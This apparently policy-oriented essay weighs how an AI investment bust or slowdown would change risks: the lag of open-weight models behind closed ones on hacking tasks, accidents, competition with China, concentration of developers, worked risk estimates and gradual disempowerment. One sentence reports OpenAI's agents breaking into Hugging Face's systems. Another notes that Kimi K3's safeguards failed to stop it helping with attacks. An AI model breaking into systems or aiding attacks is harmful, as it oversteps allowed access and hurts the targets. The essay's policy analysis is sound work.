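In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

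| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch AI found a slightly wider gap in general ability in 2026 than in 2025. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If that applies to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the true gap in general ability is nearly eight months.

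The gap also looks larger on the hardest tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of turning software flaws into attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with the stages it could complete.

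AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A slowdown could lengthen or shorten that time. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind. If all developers slow to half speed, open-weight models need a year to reach today's frontier, and defenders have twice as long. If only the closed developers slow to half speed, they make six months of progress in a year while the open developers make twelve, and the gap disappears.

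A worldwide bust would be closer to the first case, and restrictions in the United States alone would be closer to the second, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But Chinese developers might not catch up completely. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness may have to do with distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Developers that depend on distillation would slow down when the leaders did.

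Surplus chips from bankrupt companies would probably make little difference to simple attacks. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Gangs that can already pay $1,000 for a browser attack would gain little if chip prices halved. Cheap chips would help more with running thousands of attacks at once or retraining a model to do something its developer had tried to prevent.

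Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

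A bust raises misuse risk if more advanced AI would eventually repair software faster than attackers could exploit it, because each year of delay adds another year of exposure. The delay is useful if such AI would mainly help attackers. AISI's tests cover only hacking, so they provide little evidence about the risk that someone will use AI to design a pathogen, which could be much deadlier.

### Accidents

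The number of AI accidents depends on how widely people use AI and how often it fails. Suppose a bust leads developers to cut testing, so that failures per deployment rise by half. If companies also deploy 40 percent fewer systems, total failures fall by 10 percent, but if they deploy only 20 percent fewer, total failures rise by 20 percent.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American AI companies would raise prices after a bust, which could make their products too expensive for much of society. It also expects them to seek more military and intelligence work, because government spending is more reliable. If both predictions are right, there could be fewer accidents, but some could be worse, because an autonomous weapon that fires on the wrong target does more harm than a chatbot that misleads a customer. Companies under pressure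 to save on wages might also put AI in charge of equipment that people used to run.

A rescue gives the state a chance to demand better testing, but secrecy around military projects could hide failures from outside experts. Limits on new data centers might slow deployment by raising the price of AI a little, but they would not change how developers test the models they already have.

### Whether China would gain

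Chatham House mainly argues that an American bust would help China. If American companies retreated to expensive products and government contracts, Chinese companies could sell cheap open-weight models to everyone else, especially in developing countries. A country that built Chinese AI into its hospitals or power grid would find it costly to switch later. Chatham House warns of espionage, hidden backdoors and switches that could turn the systems off. It also expects Chinese and Western rules on AI to diverge further, which would make international agreements harder to reach.

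Chatham House thinks China could withstand a bust better because the state and universities support much of its AI work and its companies emphasize practical uses over breakthroughs. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute similarly says that China depends less on speculative share prices because it concentrates on using AI in factories, logistics and public services.

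The political scientist Graham Allison also warns that a failed American bet on AI would disrupt the country's defense plans and damage the world's confidence in American power, according to Huxiu's *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026). He says Chinese models perform almost as well as the best American ones at 1 percent of the price. AISI's figures support that price for DeepSeek V4-Pro but not for GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the same test.

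China's stock market is the best evidence that its AI companies are vulnerable to a bust. By late October 2026 the STAR50, an index of leading Chinese technology companies, had fallen 40 percent in less than four months, according to NDTV's *In China, The AI Bubble Has Already Burst*. The Nasdaq was then only 6 percent below its record. Two Chinese chipmakers, MetaX and Moore Threads, had lost half their value since July, and investors expected technology companies to have more trouble selling shares.

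The crash has not cut off all funding, since Z.ai raised another $5 billion in September. China's losses are unlikely to spread far abroad because the country restricts foreign investment, according to a CNN report cited in The Week's *Why China’s AI bubble is bursting*. But an American bust could spread to China through trade. Chinese companies that make optical parts for American data centers have already lost about 60 percent of their value, partly because Washington is moving toward banning their products.

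A *Foreign Affairs* article from November 2026 questions another part of the argument, that China is better at putting AI to use. According to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the article, American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. When small Chinese hospitals tried DeepSeek's model, they lacked the systems to collect the data it needed. This evidence weakens the claim about AI use inside China, but poorer countries might still buy Chinese models because they are cheap.

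Chatham House based its argument partly on the belief that language models had reached a plateau, which progress in 2026 has not supported. Most of the argument still holds, because a bust caused by debt or high interest rates could still push American companies toward expensive products.

S&P Global Ratings considers the outcome of the US-China AI race uncertain, according to The Tribune's *US-China AI race could face financial setbacks, mass layoffs*. S&P thinks China has a growing lead in electricity supply and is better at national planning, but American export controls limit its access to chips. China also risks building too many data centers because local governments invest aggressively.

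China might win many AI customers without overtaking the United States in building the most capable systems. Allison says that Chinese AI companies spend about a tenth as much as American hyperscalers. If a bust cut American spending by 20 percent and Chinese spending stayed the same, the Americans would still spend about eight times as much.

Restrictions in the United States alone could raise the overall risk of losing control of AI if they were severe and lasted for years. Suppose careful developers have an 80 percent chance of building the first dangerous system and would have a 5 percent chance of losing control of it. If reckless developers built it first, they would have a 15 percent chance of losing control. The overall risk is then 7 percent. If restrictions reduce the careful developers' chance of being first to 60 percent, the risk rises to 9 percent. To bring it back to 7 percent,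 the careful developers would have to use the extra time to cut their own risk from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the developers who overtake are more reckless than those they pass. The limits on data centers that new governors have promised would probably delay American developers by no more than about three months, even without relocation, which is less than most estimates of how far behind Chinese models are. A national halt of a year or more would be much more likely to change who leads.

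### Whether fewer or more developers would remain

An investment bust would probably leave fewer frontier developers. Training would still be expensive, and companies without a profitable business would run out of money or sell themselves to a hyperscaler. The Financial Times, in a report cited by The Week, noted that intense price competition from open-weight models also makes it harder for developers to earn enough to pay for stronger models. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues that cheap secondhand chips would not let newcomers challenge the largest companies, which can afford the latest hardware.

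A slowdown that affected only the leaders could have the opposite effect. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and other AI leaders quickly backed him. The technology analyst Dan Ives replied that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson thought either everyone would slow down or nobody would.

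Fewer developers might mean less risk, since fewer could make a disastrous mistake. If six developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 11 percent. With three developers, it would be about 6 percent. Three developers would also find it easier to agree on safety rules, and inspectors would have fewer laboratories to visit.

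A small number of developers could gain dangerous amounts of power. If one company supplied most of the world's AI, a hidden flaw in its models could affect hospitals, banks and armies at once. Governments would struggle to punish a company they depended on. With more developers, customers could switch, and researchers at one company could expose problems in another's models.

The size of the leader's advantage may matter as much as the number of rivals. A developer with a one-year lead can spend six months testing a worrying model and still be first, while a developer with a two-month lead cannot. The leader could therefore become more careful if a bust ruined its closest competitors, but a slowdown that let five others catch up could make all of them less careful.

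A rescue might leave the state owning part of the industry. Allison reports that Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman all want the US government to become a major shareholder in AI companies, even without a crisis. Public ownership could let officials stop a dangerous project, but it could also give a president direct influence over systems useful for surveillance or war. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, warns that another bailout that mainly helped the wealthy would probably increase polarization. Voters might then elect a government more willing to abuse its control over AI.

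### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a slowdown delays advanced AI by two years, and researchers use the time to cut the one-time risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent. Suppose also that each added year brings a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe from misuse. The delay then lowers misalignment risk by 2 percentage points but adds about 1 point of misuse risk, so total risk falls by about 1 point.

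| Misuse risk per added year | Misuse risk over two years | Change in misalignment risk | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | +0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 points | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 point | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1.5 points | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The slowdown becomes harmful when misuse adds more than 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk a year. Summing the two risks counts futures with both catastrophes twice, and correcting for this raises the threshold to about 1.1 points.

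The result depends heavily on how well people use the time. If researchers cut misalignment risk only from 10 to 9 percent, the threshold falls to 0.5 points a year, and the slowdown in the original example has no net benefit. The same happens if misalignment risk falls to 8 percent but mergers or a race with China add 1 point of structural risk.

The calculation also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Someone who considers a permanent loss of control twice as bad as a terrible but recoverable attack would accept up to 2 points of misuse risk a year.

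### Rapid job loss without a slowdown

The worst case for the idea of an economic brake is that AI displaces workers quickly while compute keeps growing. People would then suffer a severe shock, but dangerous AI would arrive no later than it otherwise would.

Workers would lose bargaining power, since employers could use AI during a strike. Governments would also collect less tax on wages. If AI eliminated 5 percent of the roughly $13 trillion that American employers pay workers each year, workers would lose $650 billion a year. At an assumed tax rate of 30 percent, governments would lose $195 billion. If employers kept the $650 billion as profit and paid a 21 percent tax on it, governments would recover about $137 billion. That would leave governments $58 billion short just as more people needed help, and more dependent on companies for revenue.

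*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of change could end in catastrophe even if no AI system seized power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to listen to its citizens.

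People might try to stop this by voting for limits on AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. At first, people might live well while losing influence over how the economy uses its resources. Later, AI companies could outbid them for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs.

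Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome. If they are right, a delay spent only on technical alignment research would leave the problem unsolved.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers such a smooth decline unlikely. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, protests and new laws. Like Geoffrey Miller, he thinks displaced professionals may be in a good position to organize. He also doubts that AI would spread evenly around the world. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI.

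Jedlička's criticism makes a quiet, worldwide loss of human influence less plausible, but it does not make rapid displacement safe. He imagines a conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people whom AI has displaced. Such a conflict might lead to sensible limits or to violence and repression. His evidence is mainly historical analogies, and Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on reasoning about incentives, so neither provides a basis for estimating how likely any of these outcomes is.

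If political power depends partly on being needed, as it did for the American dockworkers, setting rules for AI will be easier for people before it can replace most of them.
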